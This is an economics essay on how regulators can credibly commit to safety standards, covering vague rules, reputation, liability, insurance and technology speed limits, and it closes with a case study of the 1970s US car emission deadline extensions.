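Baker and Raskolnikov reach the opposite conclusion about companies that need permission first, as a developer does before a review. They assume a cautious regulator, who is more likely to approve a proposal that clears the standard easily than one that barely clears it. If the farm captured half its waste and its chance of approval equalled its margin over the requirement, a known requirement of 40 per cent would give it a 10 per cent chance, while a requirement equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent would give it a 15 per cent chance.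 Uncertainty helps the applicant because a very low requirement improves its chance of approval, while a proposal that falls short is refused whether it misses by a little or a lot. Developers may therefore be content with vague rules when they face a cautious reviewer, even if they would want clear ones when they faced fines.

### How people respond to vague standards

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested the theory in a laboratory in Jena, Germany. Participants chose how much of an activity to engage in by moving a slider, which showed the payoffs for each position in numbers and as a graph. Hoeppner and Lyhs varied the range in which the legal threshold could lie. As the range widened, participants first overcomplied, choosing less of the activity than the efficient level, and eventually undercomplied, choosing more. Activity followed a U-shape, so care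 rose and then fell, as it does in the table for the pass-or-fail review.

People overcomplied only when the threshold varied little, so the range in which uncertainty makes people more careful may be narrow. Compliant choices became steadily rarer as the threshold varied more. Hoeppner and Lyhs also report that even the smallest amount of variability made individual choices erratic and stopped the standard from coordinating what people did, which the theory does not predict.

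The participants could see the payoff of every choice, but a developer has to estimate the odds for itself, and experts do this badly. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* reports an experiment in which 215 law students considered four cases. The results largely support a model in which lawyers' estimates of how a court will rule vary widely. The model also predicts that a lawyer's estimate depends strongly on how they would have decided the case. Two developers with the same product and the same rules could therefore prepare for quite different reviews.

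That scatter may be useful if developers differ. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, show how uncertainty can make up for applying the same standard to everyone. Suppose safeguards cost one developer 60s² and another 100s². If the line is known to be 0.4, both stop there. If the line is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first chooses about 0.53 and the second about 0.50, so the one with cheaper safeguards does more, as it should. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this smoothing. The difference is small compared with the gap between the two optimal levels, 0.83 and 0.5.

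They also describe a second effect, projection. If the law requires care that is reasonable for an average party, a party that doesn't know the average will estimate it partly from its own costs. A party with low safeguard costs will infer that others have low costs too, and that the law therefore requires a lot of care. Lawyers' estimates lean towards their own judgment for a similar reason, because their knowledge of the standard is limited and not because their thinking is biased. Projection would push developers in the right direction, but only if they are roughly right about how typical they are.

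Uncertainty may also affect which firms take part. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, models an authority that must decide which firms may lawfully take some action. According to Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's summary, making firms less sure how the authority will judge them can improve the selection of firms that go ahead. The pass-or-fail example contains only one kind of developer, so uncertainty cannot improve selection there. It only deters the developer or causes it to lose an approval.

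### Waiting for the regulator to make up its mind

A developer can sometimes postpone a decision until it knows where the line is. Suppose the line is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. A developer that has to choose now does best with 0.2, which passes half the time and earns 16.8 on average. If it could learn the line first, it would meet it and earn 24, so it would accept a delay that reduced its earnings by up to 7.2. Society gains more from the developer knowing the line, since average welfare rises from 6.8 to 24 when the developer no longer wastes work on a product that the regulator blocks. The developer may therefore go ahead when society would prefer it to wait or to ask the regulator for an answer.

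Regulators can be slow to clarify what the law requires. According to *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017), the American tax authorities needed ten years and three attempts to interpret one important unclear term. Few developers would delay a product that long.

The more practical way to wait is to build the product now with modest safeguards and add more if the regulator asks. Suppose late work costs 50 per cent more than early work. The developer then starts at 0.2, and if the line turns out to be 0.6, it spends 38.4 on repairs that would have cost 25.6 earlier. It would do the extra work early only if it thought the chance of the stricter line was at least two-thirds, which is the early cost divided by the late cost. Even if late work cost three times as much as early work, the chance would have to be at least 64 per cent, because the developer would drop the product and lose its 40 rather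 than pay 76.8 for repairs. A developer that can repair or drop the product later therefore has a strong reason to leave out early safeguards when the line is unclear.

### Doubt about whether the regulator will insist

The same comparison of costs applies when the requirement is clear but the developer is unsure whether the regulator will enforce it. Take the safeguard worth 20 that costs 10 early or 25 late. A regulator with discretion always waives it, but suppose the developer thinks the regulator will insist on it with probability q. Skipping the safeguard then costs 25q on average and building it costs 10, so the developer builds it if q is at least 0.4. Society gains 10 without the regulator having to act.

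The developer will add the safeguard even if it thinks the regulator probably won't insist on a repair, as long as it is unsure enough that skipping looks worse on average. But doubt too small to change the developer's decision leaves society worse off than no doubt at all. If q is 0.3, the developer still skips the safeguard, and three times in ten the regulator insists on a repair that costs 5 more than it is worth. Society loses 1.5 on average, compared with nothing under a regulator that everyone knows will give way.

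In general, the required probability of enforcement is the cost of the safeguards divided by what the developer loses if the regulator acts. A standard of 0.625 needs a 78 per cent chance of enforcement, while a standard of 0.4 needs only 32 per cent. A developer may therefore take seriously a threat to enforce a modest standard and ignore a threat to enforce a demanding one, even if it considers the same regulator equally likely to carry out both.

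In the formula, a higher chance of punishment and a heavier punishment deter equally well, but people may not respond to them equally. Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, ran an experiment in which some participants could take from others and a third party decided, on uncertain evidence, whether to punish them. The participants who could take responded strongly to the probability of punishment they expected, but not to the size of the penalty. If developers behave the same way, a regulator that wants early safeguards should make the threat of punishment credible before it asks for larger fines.

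Larger fines could even make the threat of punishment less believable. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) presents a model in which people may become less willing to impose a heavy fine when the law is unclear, which weakens the deterrent. In Baumann and Friehe's experiment, however, the quality of the evidence affected punishers' decisions, but the size of the penalty and the amount of harm did not. Neither experiment reproduces the pressures on a regulator that has to explain a refusal to a minister and a disappointed industry.

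### A regulator that many developers are watching

A regulator that reviews many products has a reason to order a late safeguard even when doing so is a mistake in that case. The order leaves society 5 worse off, but if it leads the next developer to build the safeguard early, society gains 10.

This reason disappears if everyone knows which developer will be the last and is certain that the regulator does only what is best at the time. The regulator will give way to the last developer because there are no later developers to impress. Insisting with the second-to-last developer would not change that, so the regulator will give way there too, and so on back to the first.

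A small doubt about whether the regulator is flexible stops the unravelling. Suppose two developers act in turn, and both think there is a 16 per cent chance that the regulator is strict and always insists on the safeguard. Otherwise it is flexible and weighs the consequences. If the first developer skips the safeguard, a flexible regulator can gain by imitating a strict one. If it did so every time, the second developer would learn nothing from seeing it insist, so in equilibrium it insists two times in seven. The first developer therefore faces a 40 per cent chance that the regulator will insist (16 per cent from the strict type and 24 from the flexible one), which is just enough to make it build early. A second developer that has seen the regulator insist puts the chance that it is strict at 16 in 40, or 0.4, so it is also on the borderline. If it builds half the time, the flexible regulator's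 gain just makes up for the 5 it loses by insisting.

The belief that the regulator is strict has to reach 0.4 with one developer, but only 0.16 with two to come, 0.064 with three and about 0.01 with five, because each extra developer multiplies the requirement by 0.4. The effect weakens towards the end, when the regulator has few developers left to influence and the last ones go back to skipping the safeguard. It also requires later developers to see what happened, so a regulator that settles its cases in private loses most of the benefit.

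Evidence from American water pollution rules suggests that companies pay attention to how a regulator treats others. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimate that one additional fine reduces violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. They attribute this to the regulator's reputation, since the fine deterred other plants almost as much as the fined plant. But a fine for a routine violation is much easier to impose than an order whose costs exceed its benefits, or a refusal to let a useful product be sold. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a reputation for toughness influences other companies than that regulators can sustain one. Pollution regulators also oversee many similar plants. A regulator that reviews only two or three developers has fewer chances to show that it will insist on its demands, and insisting is harder each time.

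## Ways to make the regulator's word binding, and what they cost

A regulator must review many products to build a reputation for insisting on safeguards, and that reputation weakens as the last products approach. Other methods can make the regulator's word binding sooner, or make it matter less, but each involves a trade-off.

### Writing the standard into law

The most direct way to bind the regulator is a law that sets the standard and gives the regulator no power to waive it, but the standard has to be roughly right. In the running model, a fixed standard between 0.4 and about 0.707 does better than a regulator that decides at the review and considers only the public. Below 0.4, the regulator has to approve products it would otherwise have blocked, and above about 0.707, the developer builds nothing.

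*Lobbies, Delegation and the Under-investment Problem in Regulation* (Evans, Levine and Trillas, 2006) describes how Chile wrote its rules for electricity and other utilities into very detailed laws in the late 1980s. The laws prescribe the formulas for price reviews and are hard to change under Chile's political system. Chile attracted a lot of foreign investment, but the laws made no provision for the severe drought of the late 1990s, which caused shortages in an electricity system that relied on hydropower. A contract binding a regulator to its promise would have the same problem, according to *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackman and Zeckhauser, 1992), because it would have to cover a vast number of contingencies, many of them unforeseeable.

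A legislature can also change its mind. In *Price cap regulation with limited commitment* (Bouvard and Jullien, 2025), a regulator caps the price a network operator may charge and is bound by the cap until a chance to change it arrives at random. Once the operator has built the network, the regulator is tempted to cut the price to the running cost. The operator may respond by building too little, because a regulator facing a small network prefers to keep the price high enough to pay for expansion.

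We can use the same device to work out how long a safety law has to last. Suppose a law survives for five years on average, with the same chance of repeal at every moment, and the regulator gives way once it is repealed. The safeguard that costs 10 early and 25 late is worth adding early only if there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the regulator will insist on it. The law provides that chance if the review comes within about 4.6 years. A standard of 0.625 needs a 78 per cent chance, so the review must come within about 1.2 years. A demanding standard for a product that takes a long time to develop therefore needs a much more durable law.

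### Giving the decision to a stricter agency

A government can instead hand the decision to an agency whose priorities differ from its own. In Evans and colleagues' model, a regulator sets a utility's prices after the utility has invested, which creates a hold-up problem if the regulator cares only about consumers. A regulator that favours the industry enough will set a price that makes investment worthwhile, and consumers gain because costs fall. If it favours the industry too much, it sets the price so high that consumers would have been better off without the investment.

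Safety review needs the opposite bias, toward overweighting harm, because here the developer exploits the regulator's reluctance to act. Suppose an agency can only approve or block, ignores profit, and counts each unit of harm as 1.6 units. It will block any product with safeguards below 0.625, which is the right threshold, without having to be bound in advance. If it counts each unit of harm as more than about 2.05 units, its threshold rises above 0.707 and the developer gives up the product.

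The right bias toward safety depends on the product. Suppose the agency can order late repairs and counts their cost in full. If a safeguard costs 10 to build early and 25 to add late, the agency should value safety at 2.5 times its real worth. It will then order a missing safeguard whenever the safeguard is worth more than 10, which is when the developer should have built it. If adding it late cost only 15, the right multiple would be 1.5. In a model by Spulber and Besanko (1992), a president commits an environmental agency to future actions by choosing a director whose preferences differ from the president's own. Evans and colleagues report that Spulber and Besanko call this mechanism imperfect because the president has to choose before knowing the economic conditions in which the agency will act.

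Delegation also moves the commitment problem, because the government must now be able to promise that it won't overrule the agency. Evans and colleagues cite studies finding that the agency's independence is not credible in some countries. The British government established the independence of its utility regulators in law, while Spain's energy regulator remained largely under government control.

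### A relationship with no last round

A regulator can keep its word without legal backing if nobody can foresee a last product. Suppose a new developer arrives every year indefinitely, and each has a safeguard worth 20 that costs 10 to build early and 25 to add late. Developers build it early until the regulator first waives the requirement, and never do so after that. If one of them skips it, insisting on the repair costs society 5 that year but protects a gain of 10 in every later year. Insisting is the regulator's best choice if it values next year's results at least a third as much as this year's.

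The condition is harder to meet when late repair is very expensive. If the repair cost 100, insisting on it would lose 80, and the regulator would have to value next year's results at almost nine-tenths of this year's. A regulator that valued them at exactly nine-tenths would keep its word if a new product arrived every year, but not if one arrived every two years.

In *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions*, Gilbert and Newbery (1994) study a repeated game of this kind between a utility and a regulator that is tempted to pay too little for past investment. They find that efficient investment can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium under a wider range of conditions if the regulator has a constitutional duty to pay an adequate return on prudent investment. Together, a law and a long relationship can therefore sustain efficient investment in cases where the relationship alone would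 be too weak. But even a promise that a regulator can keep may fall short of the ideal one. In *Regulation Games*, which uses an earlier version of the game, they find that under the policies that sustain efficient investment, the regulator must pay too little for capital in some circumstances.

Blackman and Zeckhauser describe the need for future investment as a hostage that keeps regulators to their word. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American electric utilities had overestimated demand and needed no new plants for several years, which removed this restraint. State regulators then refused to let them charge customers for part of what they had spent on nuclear plants. A 1987 government estimate put the eventual total at $5–6 billion, about 6 per cent of utilities' investment in nuclear plants since 1974. Blackman and Zeckhauser suggest building smaller plants more often, so that the regulator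 always needs new investment soon. For product safety, this favours reviewing many small releases over one very large one.

Evans and colleagues raise two objections to relying on repeated games. Such games can have infinitely many equilibria, and after a broken promise both sides would rather start again than carry out the punishment. The second objection has less force in safety review, because developers punish the regulator by skipping safeguards, which saves them money. They don't want to start again, so a regulator that has given way once may find it very hard to make them believe it again.

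### Reviewing while safeguards are still cheap

An earlier review removes the need for a promise. At the late review, the regulator waives the safeguard worth 20 because adding it then would cost 25. Suppose it also reviews the design halfway through development, when adding the safeguard would cost 16. It will then order the safeguard if it is missing, and a developer that foresees this builds it at the start for 10. The extra review can come at any point before the cost of adding the safeguard exceeds its value.

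A checkpoint also works well under uncertainty. In an earlier example, the safeguard was worth 20 on average. If it has a one-in-four chance of being worth 80 and is otherwise worth nothing, ordering it at the checkpoint gains 4 on average and waiting until the review gains 13.75, so the regulator waits. If it is certain to be worth 20, waiting gains nothing, so the regulator orders it at the checkpoint. In all four cases of that example, the checkpoint leads to the same results as the best conditional rule fixed in advance, without the regulator promising anything.

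Blackman and Zeckhauser found that some states began to require electric utilities to submit investment plans every two or three years, and regulators judged the plans before the utilities spent the money. One drawback for safety is that a regulator that took part in a decision finds it hard to call the decision unwise later. The regulator also has to understand a half-finished product, and the developer can rush the choices that are hardest to reverse so that they come before the review.

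### Promising not to look again

Some promises commit the regulator to do less, such as a promise never to re-examine something it has approved. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, ask when a regulator should make that promise. One of their examples is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which American regulators cleared in 2014. Six years later, they sued Facebook over anti-competitive behaviour.

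In this model, the regulator decides whether to allow an activity before anyone knows how good or bad its effect is. If the regulator allows it and the firm goes ahead, everyone learns the effect in the first period. The regulator can then let the activity continue through a second period, which may be longer, or make the firm undo it at a cost to the firm. It orders the firm to undo the activity only if the future harm exceeds that cost.

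In this invented example, the activity earns the firm 4 a period. Including that profit, society gains 20 a period with probability 3/4 and loses 30 a period with probability 1/4. The second period counts twice as much as the first.

| Cost of undoing the activity | Does the regulator undo it if it is harmful? | Firm's expected profit | Society if the regulator may look again | Society if it promises not to |
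| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | yes | 2.5 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 50 | yes | −2.5, so it stays out | 0 | 22.5 |
| 70 | no | 12 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

The promise is worth making only in the middle row, where the firm would otherwise stay out for fear of having to undo the activity. At a cost of 30 the promise does harm, because the firm would have gone ahead without it and society would have to live with the harmful version. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a second look can deter a beneficial activity only if the firm has less to gain from the activity than society does.

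Compensation would be better than the promise. If the regulator paid the firm 10 whenever it ordered the activity undone, the firm in the middle row would break even and go ahead, and society would get 25. Where compensation is impossible, the regulator could promise a lenient second review that lets slightly harmful activities continue. Ottaviani and Wickelgren consider this promise much harder to make believable. Outsiders can see whether a regulator has reversed an approval, but they can rarely tell which standard it applied.

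A regulator that gives up the second look also loses some of its influence over the firm's behaviour. If only the firm knows how the activity is turning out, it may behave better than it would like in order to persuade the regulator to let the activity continue. For example, a merged company might keep its prices low. But Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a firm that expects a second look will make the activity more expensive to undo than is best for society. They give Facebook's integration of WhatsApp with its own platform as an example.

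For early safeguards, the promise helps only when a developer would otherwise abandon a worthwhile product because it fears the regulator will be strict later. It doesn't help when a developer skimps on safeguards because it expects leniency, and it makes a mistaken approval more harmful.

### Making the developer pay for the harm

Liability avoids the credibility problem by making the developer pay for any harm. Skipping the safeguard worth 20 would add 20 to expected damages, so the developer builds it for 10. The regulator never has to order a repair that costs more than it is worth.

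In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) lists four factors in choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. In Shavell's earlier model of combining the two, liability leads each party to adjust its care to its own risk, which a uniform standard does not, but the adjustment is too weak if the party expects to pay for only part of the harm.

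Of the two products, one would cause harm of 60 without safeguards and has an ideal safeguard level of 0.375. The other would cause harm of 140 and has an ideal level of 0.875. Suppose both earn enough that their developers will build them under any of these rules, and each developer expects to pay for 80 per cent of the harm its product causes.

| Rule | Safeguards on the safer product | Safeguards on the more dangerous product | Average loss compared with the ideal |
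| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard of 0.625, no liability | 0.625 | 0.625 | 5 |
| Liability only | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.45 |
| Liability and a standard of 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.7 | 1.23 |

With liability in place, the best standard falls from 0.625 to 0.375. The standard needs to correct only the safer product, because liability already pushes the riskier one past it. If the developers expected to pay for less than about 60 per cent of the harm, liability would be too weak to help, and the regulator should go back to 0.625 for both products. Shavell proves more generally that liability alone is best when parties are sure to pay in full, and that regulation alone does as well as both together when they expect to pay very little.

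Safety regulation can also make up for unclear law. According to Ottaviani and Wickelgren, Kolstad and co-authors (1990) show that uncertainty about how a court will judge negligence leads to inefficient care, and that a suitable regulation can correct this. The regulator would have to know whether the uncertainty leads developers to take too much care or too little.

Liability works badly when the harm is larger than the developer's assets. Suppose the running model's expected harm of 100 comes from a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 in damage, and the developer has only 200. It can pay at most a fifth of the damage, so it chooses safeguards of 0.125, as it would if courts held it liable for only a fifth.

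### Insurance as a private review

A government can require the developer to insure against harm it cannot pay for. An insurer that bases its premium on the risk then acts as a reviewer, but it can charge more to cover a product without the safeguard instead of blocking it. It has a reason to do so because it pays if there is an accident.

In the running model, requiring the developer to insure against the whole loss of 1,000 would end the product, just as full liability would. Requiring cover of 400 would leave the developer with a profit of 5 and lead it to choose safeguards of 0.25, twice what it would choose with 200 in assets and no insurance. The developer could afford cover of at most about 470, so insurance alone would raise safeguards only to about 0.29, well short of 0.625.

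These figures assume that the insurer can see how good the safeguards are. If it cannot, the premium does not depend on them, and the developer has no reason to add any. Economists call this loss of care moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can charge for risk, monitor customers, refuse cover, impose safety codes and pay for safety research. They have also cut prices to win business, encouraged customers to comply only superficially, and helped them hide information.

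Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customers, where the market does little to discipline developers. For developers of the most advanced AI models, Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, encouraging a specialised insurer, preferably one the developers own jointly, and barring a company from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though that company did not fund the research. An insurer can't commit for long, because it can raise its premium at each renewal. A developer that expects a government rescue after a disaster will also take less care, so insurance does not entirely remove the need for a credible government.

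### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

Regulators often hold several of these powers at once. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies how to combine three of them: approval before sale, withdrawal afterwards, and liability. In its model, a firm pays for tests that gradually reveal whether its product is good or bad, and can give up, keep testing or start selling. Learning continues during sale, possibly at a different speed, and bad news can lead to withdrawal. Without regulation, the firm would sell at once and never withdraw, because it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad.

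Liability and withdrawal affect early testing differently, even when both would take a bad product off the market at the same point. Liability reduces the firm's expected earnings, so the firm has less reason to pay for tests. Under the withdrawal rule, the firm can keep a product on sale longer if it starts with better evidence, so if testing is cheap, it tests longer before launching than it would under liability.

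The best combination of approval rules, withdrawal rules and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If these outside benefits are small and the regulator sets the ideal thresholds for approval and withdrawal, the firm tests too much. It would earn the full reward from approval but bear none of the harm from a bad product, so it keeps looking for results good enough to pass. Making the firm liable for harm corrects this. If the outside benefits are large, the firm gives up too early, and the regulator should drop liability and be more lenient about approval and withdrawal than would otherwise be ideal.

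Henry and colleagues compare this theory with practice. Makers of ordinary products face little review and substantial liability. Aircraft makers face both review and liability, but their certification is fairly lenient. Drug makers face demanding trials but rarely liability. This pattern fits the theory, but it could have other explanations, such as the difficulty of proving in court which drug caused an illness. American courts have also disagreed about whether approval should protect a firm from lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that approval protected the maker of a medical device, and in 2009 that it did not protect a drug maker sued over a label.

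Testing in this model reveals whether a product is good but cannot improve it. The argument for leniency is therefore about how much a firm should learn before it sells a valuable product. A developer that could also improve the product might respond to leniency by improving it less.

### Rules the regulator would still want to follow

Another approach is to find a rule that the regulator will never want to abandon, so that no commitment is needed. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) provides a starting point, with a model in which a firm develops a technology step by step and privately learns whether it is harmful. The regulator does not know what the firm might learn, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. It can achieve this by charging a fixed fee for taking part, then letting the firm develop freely up to a hard limit.

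Below the limit, the fee does not change with further development, so a firm that receives bad news has a strong incentive to stop. The limit protects the public against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the firm is hopeful enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would stop. They show that without a hard limit the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. If the regulator learns too, it should move the limit as its beliefs change. Koh and Sanguanmoo doubt liability could replace the limit, since proof of harm may arrive too late and firms cannot pay for all the harm they might cause.

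Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning through the passage of time and ask whether the regulator would stick to its policy. Their answer is a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology at each date, which changes as the regulator learns. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself with its own information.

For example, suppose a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being good. In each of two periods, a good technology is worth 10 to the firm and to society, and a bad one costs the firm 10 and society 30. Nobody can undo its release, and by the second period everyone will know which kind it is. On average, the firm gets 12 from immediate release and 8 from waiting, so it would release the technology at once. Society gets 4 on average from immediate release and 8 from waiting. The speed limit therefore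 forbids release in the first period and allows it in the second if the technology is good, which the regulator will still want to do when the second period comes.

A policy can fail this test in three ways. The firm may change its behaviour to influence the regulator's next decision. The regulator may learn enough to rule out the possibilities that originally justified the policy. Or the regulator may lose its reason to follow through once the technology has advanced. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that passes the test and gives the best worst-case result, whatever the firm learns and however the model allows its interests to differ from society's. A firm that goes more slowly than the cap does no damage. It is at least as willing as the regulator to take risks, so if it holds back, the regulator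 would also have wanted it to.

The result requires that the firm always prefers more risk than society does, and that the regulator can detect and prevent any breach of the cap. It also leaves out the firm's choice of whether to invest in safeguards, which is central to the safeguards problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for a technology that becomes safer over time, but the firm cannot pay to make it safer. If the firm in the example could prove at the start that its safeguards made the technology good, the regulator would lift the cap at once, and the firm would earn 20 instead of 8. It would therefore spend up to 12 on such safeguards, which is also their value to society. If the regulator could not verify the safeguards until the second period, the firm would have much less reason to add them early.

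### When a fixed rule is worse than discretion

Most of the other devices involve a trade-off between binding the regulator in advance and letting it use what it learns at the review. Suppose the harm a product would do without safeguards averages 100 but is equally likely to be higher or lower. The developer knows the figure from the start, and the regulator learns it at the review. A fixed standard of 0.625 stays the same whatever the regulator learns. A regulator that has discretion and considers only the public's interests uses the information, but approves too easily.

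| Possible harm without safeguards | Welfare with a fixed standard of 0.625 | Welfare with discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 31.25 | 27.2 |
| 60 or 140 | 31.25 | 26.9 |
| 40 or 160 | 31.25 | 34.4 |
| 20 or 180 | 31.25 | 42.2 |

Commitment is better when the regulator will learn little, and discretion is better once the harm could be more than about 52 above or below the average. A new kind of product is more likely to be in the lower rows, because nobody yet knows how dangerous it is. Discretion would be worth much less if the regulator counted the developer's profit and could only approve or block.

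A regulator can compromise by fixing the standard for one generation of products and revising it for the next. Each developer then knows the standard before it invests, and the regulator can still learn. But the ratchet effect returns. The regulator would weaken this effect by basing each revision on accident records, independent tests or research that the developers do not control, though it would also ignore some of what the developers know best.

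## Evidence from car emission deadlines and laboratory games

In the 1970s, Congress set limits on car exhaust that no manufacturer could yet meet, but it also let the regulator postpone them. American car makers had to decide how much to spend on meeting the limits without knowing whether the government would hold to them. The hearings that followed put the firms' spending, test results and explanations on the public record.

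### A deadline with a safety valve

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 1975 model-year cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than 1970 cars, and 1976 cars to emit 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) reports that the limits were deliberately set beyond what existing technology could achieve, and that each car sold in breach of them could bring a fine of up to $10,000. Ford warned Congress that the technology it knew "would not permit us to continue to produce cars after January 1, 1975", according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

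The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the limits for one year. It first had to find that the technology was not available, that a National Academy of Sciences study did not indicate otherwise, that the public interest required a delay, and that the firm had made "all good faith efforts". The last condition was meant to deter firms from falling behind on purpose to be excused.

In May 1972, EPA head William Ruckelshaus refused five applications for a one-year extension of the car emission deadline. Four American firms appealed, and in February 1973 a federal court ordered him to reconsider, because wrongly refusing an extension would do more damage than wrongly granting one. He granted the extension on 11 April, in a ruling that appears in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*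 (1973).

Ruckelshaus's staff had estimated that, at the original limits, cars making up at least 93 per cent of General Motors' sales could pass the official tests, along with 55 per cent of Ford's, 26 per cent of American Motors' and International Harvester's, and none of Chrysler's. The industry total was 66 per cent, which Ruckelshaus thought too little to meet demand. He worried even more about production, because around ten million cars would need a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that burns off pollutants, and nobody had ever mass-produced one for cars. Two suppliers of converter parts also warned of production trouble, although they would lose sales if there were a delay.

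For 1975 he set interim limits that were roughly half the 1974 ones. He set stricter limits for California, which had about a tenth of national sales. These would require a converter on every new car there, so that each firm would learn to make converters on a small scale. Time reported that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called the decision a "capitulation", while Henry Ford II promised to look for ways to soften the limits further.

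The table shows the national limits in grams per mile, taken from Chen and colleagues.

| Model years | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970–71 | 4.1 | 34 | none |
| 1973–74 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1976, as the Act required | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1975–76, as it turned out | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1977–79 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981–93 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
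| 1994 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

More delays followed the one-year extension. Congress postponed the limits in 1974, during the oil crisis. In 1975 Ruckelshaus's successor, Russell Train, granted another year, partly because converters seemed to give off sulphuric acid. The 1977 amendments moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 grams per mile. The EPA then let about a third of 1981 and 1982 petrol cars emit up to 7.0 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The original hydrocarbon limit therefore took effect five years late, the carbon monoxide limit at least six, and the nitrogen oxide limit eighteen.

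Some of this was the regulator learning rather than giving way. By 1973 Ruckelshaus believed that new medical evidence no longer justified the nitrogen oxide limit. The technology also arrived. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) dates the two-way converter, which controls hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, to 1975, and the three-way converter, which also controls nitrogen oxides, to 1981.

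### Which firms held back

Chrysler looks most like the developer who expects a waiver in the theory. In each of the three years after the Act, it spent between a tenth and a sixth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors, or about a third as much per dollar of sales. In September 1972 it saved about $5 a car by choosing a converter supplier with little experience of the design it wanted instead of Engelhard, whose converters had done best in Chrysler's own tests. Engelhard alleged that Chrysler was punishing it for its optimistic testimony about converters at the 1972 hearings. Ruckelshaus could not determine whether this was true, but he found that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save money.

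He nevertheless concluded, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had acted in good faith. His decisive reason was that the opposite finding could force the company to close in 1975, at great cost to its workers, its suppliers and the public. This is an example of the hold-up problem, because the law made good faith a condition of relief, but when the time came the penalty for failing to meet it was too damaging to impose.

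Ford and General Motors did much more. They committed money to factories and tools in time to put converters on all their 1975 cars, while engineers were still working on the design. Three of the six cars in General Motors' latest test fleet met the original limits after 50,000 miles. Both firms prepared while also asking for relief, as the theory predicts for a firm that is unsure whether the regulator will insist. Losing a year's sales would have cost far more than getting ready, so even a modest chance of enforcement justified preparing.

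The industry neglected other kinds of engine, although Honda had developed one that met the limits easily without a converter. Ruckelshaus wrote that if the American firms had started developing such engines in early 1971, large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have complied, though he admitted this was hindsight.

Some firms would probably have been late even if nobody had expected an extension. Chrysler's research spending was in line with that of American Motors after adjusting for market share, so Chrysler may have been too small to keep up. Ford said that a major design change took it 44 to 60 months, and the Act left about 44 months before the 1975 models went on sale.

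### What the patents show

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, used patents to look for the effect of the limits. They searched American patent records by keyword and technical class, and found 2,098 successful applications by firms between 1970 and 1998 for ways of controlling car exhaust. They measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the required equipment, either from the year before or averaged over the previous three years. They then fitted a negative binomial model, a standard method for count data, and let the link between strictness and patents differ across seven periods.

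Stricter rules were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the years around the two laws that demanded the largest emission cuts. The association was stronger in the earlier period, and it held for both car makers and their suppliers. For 1978–81 it was negative, but only weakly significant. Patenting began to fall in the mid-1970s and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. When Lee and colleagues accounted for patents by foreign firms, only the early 1970s still showed an additional effect on patenting by American firms.

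This is consistent with firms working hard while the deadline looked real and easing off once postponement had become routine. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 1977 delay may explain the weak years that followed, but patenting was already falling before then. They also suggest a different explanation, that the industry had worked out the three-way converter by the mid-1970s and only needed to perfect it. Making an existing invention reliable may produce few patents.

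The study has other weaknesses as a test of the theory. Its data begin in the year of the Act, so it cannot compare patenting before and after. It also assumes that equipment costs stayed the same from 1970 to 1972 and from 1984 to 1994, so its measure of strictness must have changed little in the two periods with positive results. It mainly shows that firms patented more in those years.

### Relief that was hard to get

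During the same period, the government tried to force the same carmakers to adopt new safety technology. In 1970 the federal road safety agency required cars to protect people in a crash without their having to do anything, which in practice meant airbags. The deadline was July 1973 for front seats and July 1974 for the other seats. The rule went through years of delays and reversals, and airbags spread much more slowly than catalytic converters.

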